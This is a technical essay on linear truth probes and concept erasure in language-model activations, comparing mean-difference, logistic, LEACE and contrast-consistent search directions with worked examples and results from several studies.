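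For any direction other than δ, one can choose β to make this unwanted effect arbitrarily large. δ therefore has the best worst case over all admissible scores. The theorem guarantees the sign of the change but not its size, since β·δ can be arbitrarily close to zero. It also doesn't show that δ is the most accurate probe or the strongest edit for a particular model. If the researcher knew β, adding β itself would change the score most for a given length of edit.

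### Mean projection against iterative nullspace projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran the GloVe experiment and report that mean projection removes linearly decodable gender information with one projection, while iterative nullspace projection needs 10 to 15. One projection is enough when there are two groups. With neutral words included as a third group, mean projection removed two directions and reduced accuracy to 34.14%, compared with 34.9% after 12 rounds of the iterative method. Random guessing would give 33.3%.

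Neither method removed gender completely. A small nonlinear network still classified 81.6% of words correctly after mean projection and 85.0% after 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection. Mean projection changed the rest of the vectors much less. Of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words (three per word), it replaced 8, while iterative nullspace projection replaced 43.

The iterative method looked better on some other scores. One is the correlation with human judgments of word similarity on the SimLex-999 test. The others come from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether stereotyped words are closer to male or to female names. A WEAT score of zero means no association, and a negative score means the stereotype has reversed.

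| Measure | Original vectors | Mean projection | 35 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 correlation | 0.373 | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| WEAT, career and family | 0.738 | 0.173 | 0.008 |
| WEAT, mathematics and arts | 0.584 | 0.191 | 0.084 |
| WEAT, science and arts | 0.467 | 0.110 | −0.310 |

One possible explanation was that the extra rounds had removed subtler traces of gender that mean projection missed. To test this, the researchers repeated their random-removal experiment, starting from mean projection instead of eight iterative rounds. In each of 500 runs, they removed 34 random directions, favoring those in which the vectors vary most. The SimLex-999 correlation rose to 0.478 on average, with a 95% range of 0.46 to 0.50, which includes the iterative method's 0.489. The average WEAT score matched the iterative method's for career and family, was slightly worse for mathematics and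 arts, and came close to zero for science and arts, where the iterative method had overshot.

Removing a matched number of random directions (35), without removing gender first, raised the SimLex-999 correlation to 0.447 but slightly increased the WEAT scores in most cases. Random projections therefore reduced the measured bias only after a targeted removal of gender. The WEAT results are the weaker part of this evidence, because each test uses only a handful of words and earlier research found that choosing different words can reverse the result.

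## Why logistic regression leaves information behind

Logistic regression finds the weights that minimize cross-entropy loss. These weights depend on the difference between the class means, δ, and on how much the activations vary within each class, because a good probe gives less weight to noisy directions. Projecting out a direction makes the class means equal only if that direction is parallel to δ. The logistic direction usually isn't, so projecting it out leaves part of δ in the data.

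### The best direction for classifying

Suppose the activation vectors of true and false statements both follow Gaussian (normal) distributions, with different means, μ₁ and μ₀, but the same covariance matrix Σ. This matrix lists the variance of each activation on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The density of a class at x is proportional to exp(−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)), so the log-odds that a statement is true are

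log(P(true | x)/P(false | x)) = ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁) + log(p₁/p₀)

= δᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant

The term ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x appears once with each sign and cancels, because both classes have the same Σ. A logistic probe models the log-odds as w·x + b, so with enough data it finds

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Marks and Tegmark reach the same result by first changing coordinates so that the noise is equal in every direction. Statisticians call Σ⁻¹δ Fisher's linear discriminant.

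This direction is also the best one in a sense that needs no Gaussian assumption. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove that it maximises the signal-to-noise ratio of the scores:

SNR(w) = w·δ/√(wᵀΣw)

Here Σ is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices. The numerator is the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. In the Gaussian case with balanced classes, the best threshold lies halfway between the two averages and gives an accuracy of Φ(SNR/2). Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

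If the activations are uncorrelated, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each component of δ by the variance of that activation. If they are correlated, the multiplication can also give weight to an activation that is unrelated to the label. In Jin and colleagues' coordinates S + N and N, the second activation gets a negative weight only because it cancels the noise in the first. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* reports that raw weights in brain decoding also often fall on sources with no relevant signal, so it multiplies the weights by the covariance of the data before interpreting them. For a logistic truth probe, this correction would give back the direction of δ, since ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ.

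The logistic direction matches δ only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying δ by Σ changes its length but not its direction. This holds when the noise is equal in all directions, but we have no general reason to expect it in a trained network.

Real activations are only roughly Gaussian, yet the formula describes logistic probes on them fairly well. Ying and colleagues used the covariance-weighted similarity between two probes to predict how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on another. On Llama and Qwen models, replacing the second dataset's logistic probe with Fisher's discriminant barely changed the similarities (the old and new values had a correlation above 0.99). When they used δ instead, the similarity explained 79% of the variation in performance on truth datasets, down from 98%. All their datasets were easy to classify, and they expect logistic regression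 to match Fisher's formula less closely on harder ones.

Marks and Tegmark found that the choice of direction can also matter when researchers add a vector to the activations. They tried to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false Spanish translations as true, using directions computed from statements about cities. On a scale where 1 means the model becomes as confident in the false translations as it is in true statements, δ scored 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13, although both probes classified the translations about equally well. In LLaMA-2-70B the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55.

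### A worked example

Take two uncorrelated activations with δ = (2, 2). Within each class, the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4, so Σ = diag(1, 4). The logistic weights are

Σ⁻¹δ = (2/1, 2/4) = (2, 0.5)

The average scores of the two classes differ by 2·2 + 0.5·2 = 5, and the variance of the scores is 2²·1 + 0.5²·4 = 5. The signal-to-noise ratio is 5/√5 ≈ 2.236, which gives an accuracy of Φ(1.118) ≈ 86.8%.

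The logistic weights point along (4, 1). Projecting out this direction leaves only the perpendicular one, (−1, 4). Along it, the class means differ by −2 + 8 = 6 and the variance is 1·1 + 16·4 = 65. The means are therefore 6/√65 ≈ 0.744 standard deviations apart, so a refitted probe is Φ(0.372) ≈ 64.5% accurate.

Projecting out δ instead leaves only the direction (1, −1), along which the means differ by 2 − 2 = 0. The two classes now have the same mean and covariance, so they are the same Gaussian distribution, and no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can exceed 50% accuracy.

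However, δ is a worse probe than the logistic direction. Its scores have a gap of 8 and a variance of 20, which gives a gap-to-standard-deviation ratio of 1.789 and an accuracy of 81.4%.

| Direction | Accuracy as a probe | Accuracy of a refitted probe after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, (4, 1) | 86.8% | 64.5% |
| Mean difference, (1, 1) | 81.4% | 50% |

Because the second activation is noisy, the logistic probe gives it little weight. Most of the difference between the classes in that activation therefore remains after the projection.

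### How orthogonal probes share δ

Every probe that beats the best constant guess has a positive inner product with δ. If several such probes are orthogonal, there is a limit on how much of δ they can contain between them. Let u₁, …, uₖ be orthogonal directions of length one, and define the share of δ in each as

cᵢ = uᵢ·δ/‖δ‖

By Pythagoras' theorem,

c₁² + … + cₖ² ≤ 1

with equality when the directions together span δ. If 20 orthogonal probes have equal shares, each share is at most 1/√20 ≈ 0.22, which puts each probe at least 77° from δ.

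A share of 0.22 can still be enough for an accurate probe, because accuracy depends on the gap along a direction relative to the noise along it. For Gaussian classes,

accuracy along uᵢ = Φ(cᵢ‖δ‖/2σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation within each class along uᵢ. To reach 92% with a share of 0.22, ‖δ‖ needs to be about 12.6 times σᵢ. That may sound like a lot, but in a large model small differences add up. If the class means differ by only 0.4 standard deviations in each of 1,000 activations, δ has a length of 0.4 × √1,000 ≈ 12.6 standard deviations.

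The simplest case is a label copied into many coordinates. Suppose every true statement has the vector (1, …, 1) and every false one (−1, …, −1), in d dimensions. Each coordinate is a perfect probe with a share of 1/√d, and the squared shares add up to one. As in Jiang's two-coordinate example, removing one coordinate leaves perfect copies of the label in the others, while removing δ, which points along (1, …, 1), removes every copy.

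On these noiseless data, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights would weight every coordinate equally and so find δ on the first attempt. With unequal noise, the weights are no longer equal. Suppose three copies have independent Gaussian noise with variances 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The class means differ by 2 in each coordinate, so the logistic weights are (200, 20, 2), which puts almost all the weight on the cleanest copy. Iterative nullspace projection with ideal logistic probes then gives the following results.

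| Round | Squared share of δ | Accuracy of the round's probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 81.3% |

The procedure has to remove all three dimensions to eliminate the truth information, and the first removal lowers the next probe's accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. Projecting out δ at the start would reduce every later probe to 50% accuracy.

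### How regularization changes the leak

Most training recipes add a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, known as L2 regularization. A heavy penalty keeps the weights close to zero, where the cross-entropy loss falls fastest along the covariance between the activations and the label, p₁(1 − p₁)δ. The weights settle where the pull of the penalty, 2λw, balances this:

w ≈ p₁(1 − p₁)δ/(2λ)

As the penalty grows, the logistic direction therefore turns towards δ. For a probe trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, a simple formula gives the direction at every penalty:

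w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

When λ is small compared with the variances in Σ, this is close to Σ⁻¹δ. When λ is large, λI dominates and the direction is close to δ. In the worked example, the formula gives these results:

| Penalty λ | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of a refitted probe after removing its direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 64.5% |
| 1 | 86.3% | 61.6% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 54.0% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 50.5% |

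A heavier penalty makes the probe less accurate, but removing the probe's direction then removes more of the label information. This is why a heavier penalty left less of the label for the next probe in Jin and colleagues' example. Two researchers who use the same activations but different default penalties can therefore report quite different leaks.

With little or no L2 penalty, logistic regression has a different problem. Truth datasets often have fewer statements than activation dimensions, so some set of weights usually classifies the whole training set correctly. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) explains that the logistic loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow. The direction of the weights still converges. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) states that an idealised form of gradient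 descent leads to the maximum-margin direction, which separates the classes with the widest gap. Shrinking the L2 penalty to zero leads to the same direction.

Regularization can also penalize the scores instead of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) shows that, on Gaussian data, this drives the weights towards Fisher's discriminant. A "logistic regression direction" may therefore be close to δ, Σ⁻¹δ or the maximum-margin direction, depending on how the probe is trained.

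### When only the closest points count

The maximum-margin direction, which a support vector machine also finds on separable data, depends only on the points nearest the boundary. Suppose each statement is represented by two activations. Of 100 true statements, one is at (1, 3), one at (1, −1), 49 at (2, 4) and 49 at (4, 2). The 100 false statements have the same vectors with the signs reversed.

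The first activation is at least 1 for every true statement and at most −1 for every false one. The widest gap between the classes is horizontal, and the four points at its edges determine its direction, (1, 0). The other 196 points have no influence. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves only the second activation. A new probe that classifies values above 1.5 as true has 99.5% accuracy, with one error on the statement that was at (1, −1).

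The difference between the means, which depends on all 200 points, is δ = (5.92, 5.92). Projecting it out moves every statement to either (−1, 1) or (1, −1), with 50 true and 50 false statements at each, so no classifier can do better than 50% accuracy.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues cite an earlier proof that removing a support vector machine's direction rules out a perfect new classifier, but this guarantees only that the new classifier makes at least one error. They also note a weakness of δ. A few extreme points can pull a class mean away from most of the class, and a new probe may then still classify most statements correctly after the projection.

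As an alternative, they propose projecting out the difference between the classes' Tukey medians. A Tukey median is a point chosen to maximize the smallest number of points that any hyperplane through it leaves on one side. For classes of n points in d dimensions, this projection guarantees that any linear classifier makes at least n/(d + 1) errors, and in the worst case no single projection can force many more. With 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, that is only 25 errors, so no single projection can guarantee chance accuracy on every dataset. Exact Tukey medians are also hard to compute in many dimensions, and the researchers used means in their experiments.

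### Do several good directions mean the data are redundant?

Recursive CCS finds many orthogonal truth probes that are almost equally accurate. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger showed that projecting out δ alone reduced new probes to chance accuracy. He argued that the many accurate probes were therefore not due to "intrinsic redundancy" in the data. On this view, one direction contains all the linearly decodable information, and CCS fails to find it.

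Alex Mennen replied in the comments that data can have a single direction whose removal erases the information and still be highly redundant. Suppose each activation equals a shared variable X plus slight independent noise. Projecting out the average of the activations removes the information about X, even though each activation alone contained almost all of it. A probe that reads only one activation would be nearly perfect, and so would many probes orthogonal to it.

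Roger answered that this depends on how redundancy is defined, and distinguished two kinds. Data have high "correlation redundancy" if many orthogonal directions each predict the label, and Roger agreed that real datasets have this. They have high "ablation redundancy" if the information remains after any single direction is removed. Roger wanted to rebut the idea that redundancy makes it hopeless to look for one direction that contains all the information.

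Mennen objected that ablation redundancy measures how nonlinear a feature is. Suppose the feature is a linear function of the activations, f(x) = v·x + c, and Σ is their overall covariance. For any other weights w,

Cov(v·x, w·x) = wᵀΣv

Once Σv is projected out, a new probe can use only the part of its weights orthogonal to Σv, so its scores have zero covariance with the feature v·x. One projection is therefore enough to remove any linear feature, however many copies of it there are. If the data are Gaussian, zero covariance implies independence, so the projection removes every function of v·x, including whether it exceeds a threshold. When v is the logistic direction, Σv points along δ.

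For a nonlinear feature, the next probe can do just as well as the last one even if the two don't use copies of the same information. Mennen's example is the sum x₁² + x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. Knowing x₁ changes the best estimate of the sum from 2 to x₁² + 1. If we remove x₁, we can learn exactly as much from x₂, but about the other term.

Roger's definition fits one ordinary meaning of "redundant", something we can omit without losing anything, and it suits researchers who want to delete a concept. But for a two-class label, the theorem about equal means guarantees that one projection will succeed, at least when success is measured by loss, so we can't use that success to tell whether a model stores truth once or many times. Roger agreed with another commenter that the result is not specific to neural networks.

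Mennen's definition distinguishes between datasets, but it depends on the coordinates. Whitening changes the coordinates so that all activations are uncorrelated and have a variance of one. After whitening, the squared correlations between the label and the scores of orthogonal probes add up to at most one, so no more than one of these probes can have a correlation above 0.71. In Mennen's example, a single direction then contains almost all the information about X, and the directions orthogonal to it contain only noise.

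They also disagreed about why probes leave information behind. Roger thought the truth feature was nonlinear in a way that made CCS and logistic regression bad at finding the right direction. Mennen gave the simpler explanation that CCS isn't trained to remove information, and that a probe using one copy of a label can fit as well as one that averages several. The Gaussian example supports Mennen, because its log-odds are exactly linear in the activations and the ideal logistic probe still leaves enough information for a new probe to reach 64.5%.

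### An eraser that uses both directions

LEACE, the method that makes data linearly guarded with the smallest change, uses both Σ⁻¹δ and δ. For any number of classes, *LEACE* gives the formula

r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, and Σ is now the overall covariance, which includes the gap between the classes. The whitening matrix is W = Σ^(−1/2). If Σ has no inverse, the formula uses a pseudoinverse. P is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the whitened covariances between the activations and the label.

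For a two-class label, EleutherAI's result that these covariances are a multiple of δ simplifies the formula. P becomes the projection onto the single direction Wδ:

P = WδδᵀW/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

In the product W⁻¹PW, the first W cancels with W⁻¹, and the last two multiply to Σ⁻¹. This leaves

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

The expression in square brackets is a linear score with weights along Σ⁻¹δ. LEACE computes this score for each vector and subtracts that multiple of δ. Adding δ to x raises the score by exactly one, so the edit cancels the added δ and the class means become equal.

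Using the overall covariance Σ instead of the within-class covariance Σ_w does not change the reading direction. Ying and colleagues give the relation Σ = Σ_w + p₁(1 − p₁)δδᵀ. Multiplying both sides by Σ_w⁻¹δ shows that ΣΣ_w⁻¹δ is a multiple of δ, so Σ_w⁻¹δ and Σ⁻¹δ are parallel. LEACE therefore reads along the ideal logistic direction.

In the worked example, with the overall mean at zero, the eraser is

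r(x) = x − (0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂)(1, 1)

Mean projection subtracts (0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂)(1, 1) instead. Both edits remove δ, but LEACE sets the amount to subtract mostly from the first activation, which is less noisy. LEACE's average squared change is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for mean projection.

Projecting out the logistic direction and applying LEACE both move every vector onto the line through (1, −4), but to different points. With the logistic direction projected out, a vector's position on the line is a multiple of x₁ − 4x₂, which has a different average in each class, while with LEACE it is a multiple of x₁ − x₂, which has the same average in both.

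LEACE is an oblique projection, which means it moves vectors onto the line at a slant. Linear guardedness only requires removing δ, so LEACE can use the line that minimises the average squared change. The same line is best for every inner product used to measure distance.

The LEACE paper tests its erasure method on gender in BERT's representations of biographies. A small edit reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance, which iterative nullspace projection did not achieve. A profession classifier was 77.3% accurate on the edited vectors, compared with 79.3% on the originals.

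## CCS and recursive CCS on true and false statements

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds a truth probe without labels by using the fact that a statement and its opposite can't both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a way to find knowledge in a language model's activations even when the model's output is false or people can't check the answer. In 2023 Fabien Roger ran CCS repeatedly on the same activations, forcing each new direction to be orthogonal to all earlier ones.

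### Contrast pairs and their normalization

For each yes–no question, the researcher writes one version that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", so that exactly one is true. Any two mutually exclusive answers can replace "Yes" and "No". Most of Burns and colleagues' ten datasets are standard language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, so a "true" statement is often one that gives the correct classification.

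The researcher runs both versions through the model and saves the activation vector at the last token of each, x₊ and x₋. These vectors differ because one version ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one is true and the other false. To keep the probe from picking up the wording, CCS subtracts a separate average from each version:

x̃₊ = x₊ − μ₊ and x̃₋ = x₋ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average over all "yes" versions and μ₋ the average over all "no" versions.

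This normalization removes the difference in means between the "yes" and "no" versions. Both classes then have a mean of zero, so by the theorem about equal means, no linear probe can beat a constant guess at telling them apart on these pairs. Apart from a shift of the whole dataset, this is the same edit that EleutherAI built for data with known labels. The vectors still vary along the direction of the wording difference, and only the gap between the means disappears, although *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the step as removing that direction.

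Normalization can also remove truth. Suppose that a true statement's vector has an extra t/2, a false one's has an extra −t/2, and the right answer is "yes" for a share q of the questions. If q is large, most "yes" versions are true, so μ₊ contains part of t. After the subtraction, true statements average 2q(1 − q)t and false ones −2q(1 − q)t, which leaves a difference of

4q(1 − q)t

When half the answers are "yes", this is all of t. When 90% are "yes", 36% of t remains, and when all are "yes", none of it remains. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which avoids the problem.

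*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested the extreme cases with Llama 3.1 8B, using proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. When every training solution was correct, CCS did significantly worse than with a balanced set, as the formula predicts. When every solution was incorrect, it did about as well as with a balanced set or better, which surprised the researchers. Subtracting an average preserves the variation between solutions, and CCS may have relied on some wrong solutions being more obviously wrong than others. That wouldn't explain why training only on correct solutions gave a different result.

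### The two loss terms

Like a logistic probe, a CCS probe turns the score w·x̃ + b into a probability that the statement is true. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities for the two versions of a question, the loss for that pair is

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could make it zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero.

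| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.60 |

A probe that gives every statement the same probability p has a loss of

(2p − 1)² + p² = 5(p − 0.4)² + 0.2

The best constant answer is therefore 0.4, with a loss of 0.2. (Roger's footnote giving these values has 2p² in place of 2p, but the values are right.) The optimum is below 0.5 because the confidence loss rewards probabilities near zero but not near one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, correct this by including 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋ in the minimum, which makes 0.4 and 0.6 equally good.

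To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates for "yes", p₊ and 1 − p₋, and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. This happens exactly when p₊ > p₋, or equivalently when

w·(x̃₊ − x̃₋) > 0

The constant b cancels, so accuracy depends only on the probe's direction. Anything both versions share, such as the topic of a review, cancels too. CCS accuracy is therefore the share of pairs in which the true version gets the higher score. Ranking a pair this way is easier than classifying a single statement. If the noise in the two scores is Gaussian and independent, a probe that classifies 84% of single statements correctly ranks 92% of pairs correctly. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) gives an example from a small T5 model, in which the boundary where CCS outputs 0.5 does not cleanly separate true from false statements.

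The loss also doesn't determine the sign of the direction. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives the same loss, as the first two rows of the table show, so CCS can sort statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues score each probe both ways and report the better accuracy, which takes one bit of information from the test labels. In principle, a researcher could determine the sign without labels. If CCS puts two statements in different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false sentence. Whichever group CCS puts that sentence in is the false one.

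Burns and colleagues trained each CCS probe ten times from random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest loss. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with their answers adjusted to be half "yes" and half "no", averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%.

### Which directions CCS prefers

The confidence loss contributes to CCS's accuracy beyond ruling out a constant answer of 0.5. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS on Llama-2-7b with both loss terms and with each alone. On Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, accuracy was 99% with both terms, 98% with the confidence loss alone, and 70% with the consistency loss alone. The consistency loss alone still reached only 67% when they blocked the constant answer by fixing the length of the weight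 vector and excluding directions in which the training data do not vary.

Their explanation is that a probe can be confident only along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with almost no variation, every probability is close to 0.5, so the probe is trivially consistent. The confidence loss steers CCS towards the directions with the most variance. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance.

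There is no comparable reason to expect CCS to find δ. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction that best separates the two versions from the direction in which a vector must move to turn one into the other. The two directions can differ when the activations contain another feature that is not orthogonal to the second. CCS searches for the separating direction, while δ is the average move from the false version to the true one. Projecting out a CCS direction can therefore leave part of δ behind, much as projecting out a logistic regression direction can.

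### Roger's experiments

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports tests on two models that Burns and colleagues had also used. UnifiedQA is an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 further trained to answer questions, and GPT-J is an older model trained only to predict the next token. Roger mostly used vectors from the last layer of UnifiedQA's encoder, which have 1,024 numbers each, and from GPT-J's last layer, which have 4,096.

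For each model, Roger kept only the datasets on which a supervised linear probe was at least 90% accurate, so the results describe cases in which the label is easy to decode. This filter matters most for GPT-J, for which Burns and colleagues had found an average accuracy across all ten datasets of 78.1% with logistic regression and 61.7% with CCS. Roger ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

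A single CCS probe trained on all of these datasets together was about as accurate as separate probes trained on each. This supports Burns and colleagues' finding that CCS picks up something common to different tasks.

GPT-J's results also depended on how the text ended. Adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" after the answer made last-layer CCS much less accurate, while logistic regression still worked. CCS was more accurate on the same texts when it used activations from eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer mainly holds information used to predict the next token, which may no longer depend on whether the answer was right.

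### Probes with no training

Burns and colleagues had not compared CCS with an untrained probe. Roger drew random weight vectors of length one and scored them the same way as CCS probes. These random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets.

Random directions average above 50% partly because the researcher chooses the better of each direction and its opposite. The two accuracies add up to 100%, so the average would be 50% without this choice. But if the predictions were blind guesses, the same choice would raise the average to only about 52% with 400 test pairs, the number in most of Burns and colleagues' datasets.

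The rest must come from the size of δ relative to the noise. As a rough model, suppose that the differences between the true and false versions are Gaussian, with mean δ and the same standard deviation s in every direction. In d dimensions, the component of δ along a random direction is typically about ‖δ‖/√d, and the average accuracy of a random probe is

1/2 + arctan(k)/π, where k = ‖δ‖/(s√d)

This is 75% when k = 1. In UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions, δ would then be 32 standard deviations long. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the figure is only a guide. But it shows that small differences spread over many activations can make even a random direction useful.

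Roger concluded that researchers should compare the accuracy of CCS with that of random probes rather than with 50%. Farquhar et al. and Canavan et al. both include this baseline. Burns agreed but doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, and recalled results close to chance in one narrow test. Burns also noted that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors to a fifth.

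### Twenty orthogonal directions

Recursive CCS is iterative nullspace projection with CCS in place of a supervised classifier. Roger credits the idea to Nora Belrose. With a probe trained on all the UnifiedQA datasets together, accuracy fell from 92% to 91% after the first removal and declined only slightly over 20 rounds. It declined less for UnifiedQA than for GPT-J. Roger ran only 20 rounds, so the number of accurate orthogonal directions could be much higher.

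Random probes can reach 75% accuracy, so a late probe that scores well above 50% may have gained little from CCS training. The 91% accuracy after the first removal is well above 75%. But a count of all directions that beat 50% would include many that can be found without training.

Roger ran CCS ten times on a single dataset with different starting weights and found similar directions, at least where CCS was accurate, so CCS does not pick among these directions at random. Roger considers a cosine similarity of 0.4 quite large in spaces of this size. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. But a similarity of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 66°, so "roughly the same direction" is a loose description. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS prefers high-variance directions, which could explain why different runs give similar results.

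High accuracy also doesn't mean that the probes are consistent. On held-out pairs, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than answering 0.4 every time. The probes often gave both versions a high probability, or both a low one. In the last row of the table above, for example, the probe ranks the pair correctly if the right answer is "yes", despite a loss of 1.60. Roger attributed this to overfitting and recommended more data or a heavier penalty on large weights.

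Burns replied that the published histogram of confident, consistent probabilities came from training data, which the paper hadn't mentioned. But Burns cared more about accuracy than loss, and saw CCS as a way to sort statements into two groups. On that view, the split between training and test data matters less, because researchers can always include the questions they care about in the unlabeled training set.

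### What removing δ establishes

Roger then computed δ from the normalized activations, projected it out, and trained new probes. Both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. The post's projection formula, x − (x·δ)δ, is correct only if δ is first rescaled to length one.

The theorem about equal means implies that logistic regression falls to chance, provided that the probe trains on the same statements used to compute δ. This holds whether the probe's input is a single statement or the difference x̃₊ − x̃₋. It holds for the difference because, after normalization, the average difference lies along δ both for questions whose answer is "yes" and for those whose answer is "no".

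However, the theorem does not cover every supervised probe. Burns and colleagues' logistic regression takes the two vectors side by side, with separate weights for each. If truth shifts "yes" versions in one direction and "no" versions in another, then δ is a mixture of the two directions, and projecting it out leaves information that separate weights can still use. A fall to 50% accuracy in that format would therefore be an empirical result, not a consequence of the theorem.

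For CCS, the fall to 50% accuracy is observed rather than proven. The proof does not apply because the CCS loss is not convex and does not use the labels. The algebra implies only that, on the pairs used to compute δ, the true and false versions have the same average score, whatever the weights. Accuracy could still be above 50% if the true version scored slightly higher in most pairs and much lower in a few. Roger found that CCS did not recover truth on the datasets tested.

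Roger also wrote that logistic regression "seems to be about as leaky" as CCS, citing iterative nullspace projection. The original experiments with that method concerned gender and did not compare logistic regression with CCS on the same true and false statements. The leak from logistic regression also depends on the noise and the penalty, so Roger's comparison is best read as a rough impression.

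The CCS loss supports Alex Mennen's point that CCS isn't trained to remove information. When the activations contain several exact copies of the label, a probe that uses only one copy is perfectly consistent, and its confidence loss approaches zero as the weight grows, which is also the best that a probe using every copy can do.

### Twenty features or one

Before Roger's experiments, Burns had suggested that a model might have only a few features that behave like truth, so a little extra information would be enough to identify the model's own beliefs. Roger thought the twenty directions made this harder. Picking one of twenty takes only about 4.3 bits, but combinations of the directions often work as well, after rescaling the weights and adjusting the constant. Choosing which of the twenty to include in a combination takes 20 bits.

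Burns replied that they had never claimed to find a unique direction, and that the important question is how many of the probes give different answers. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many different boundaries will sort them in the same way. On the datasets themselves, two probes that each get 92% of pairs right can disagree on at most 16% of them. They could still diverge on new questions, especially ones where the truth differs from what most people believe, and the choice of probe would matter most there.

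The result for δ made Burns more optimistic because it suggested that there is "functionally one truth-like feature/direction". It is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because removing δ guards any two-class label, however many copies of it the activations contain. Burns also suggested looking for δ without labels by using CCS to sort the statements into two groups and taking the difference between the groups' means. If CCS mislabeled a random 8% of the statements, this difference would be 84% as long as δ and point in the same direction. But CCS is more likely to mislabel pairs close to its boundary, which could change the direction of the difference.

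### Other features that satisfy the loss

A more basic problem is that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. If h is 1 for any chosen set of questions and 0 for the rest, a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h is perfectly consistent, because the probabilities add up to one, and perfectly confident, because one of them is always zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can produce these probabilities from real activations, or that training would find such a probe.

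Their experiments show that this can happen. They added "Banana" to the end of half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then trained CCS on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews fell to 50%. The 50 runs differed only in their starting weights, and many of them predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. A shift that is the same for both versions of a prompt cancels in the difference between them, so the activations must have somehow combined the added word with the answer.

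A more realistic change had a similar effect. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS mostly predicted that opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. The researchers caution that the probe may only have detected whether Alice's opinion matched the final answer. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

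Researchers have tested the accuracy of CCS on newer models more than its behavior under repeated removal, and no one seems to have published a rerun of recursive CCS on these models. In Schouten and Bloem's tests on Llama-2-7b, accuracy varied widely between datasets. Over 30 starting points, CCS averaged 99% on cities but 54% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to repeat the test with a stated opinion on mathematics problems, and most of the methods they tried lost over ten percentage points. On political statements, CCS probes agreed more with the speaker's political leaning than with factual correctness, even with prompts about correctness.

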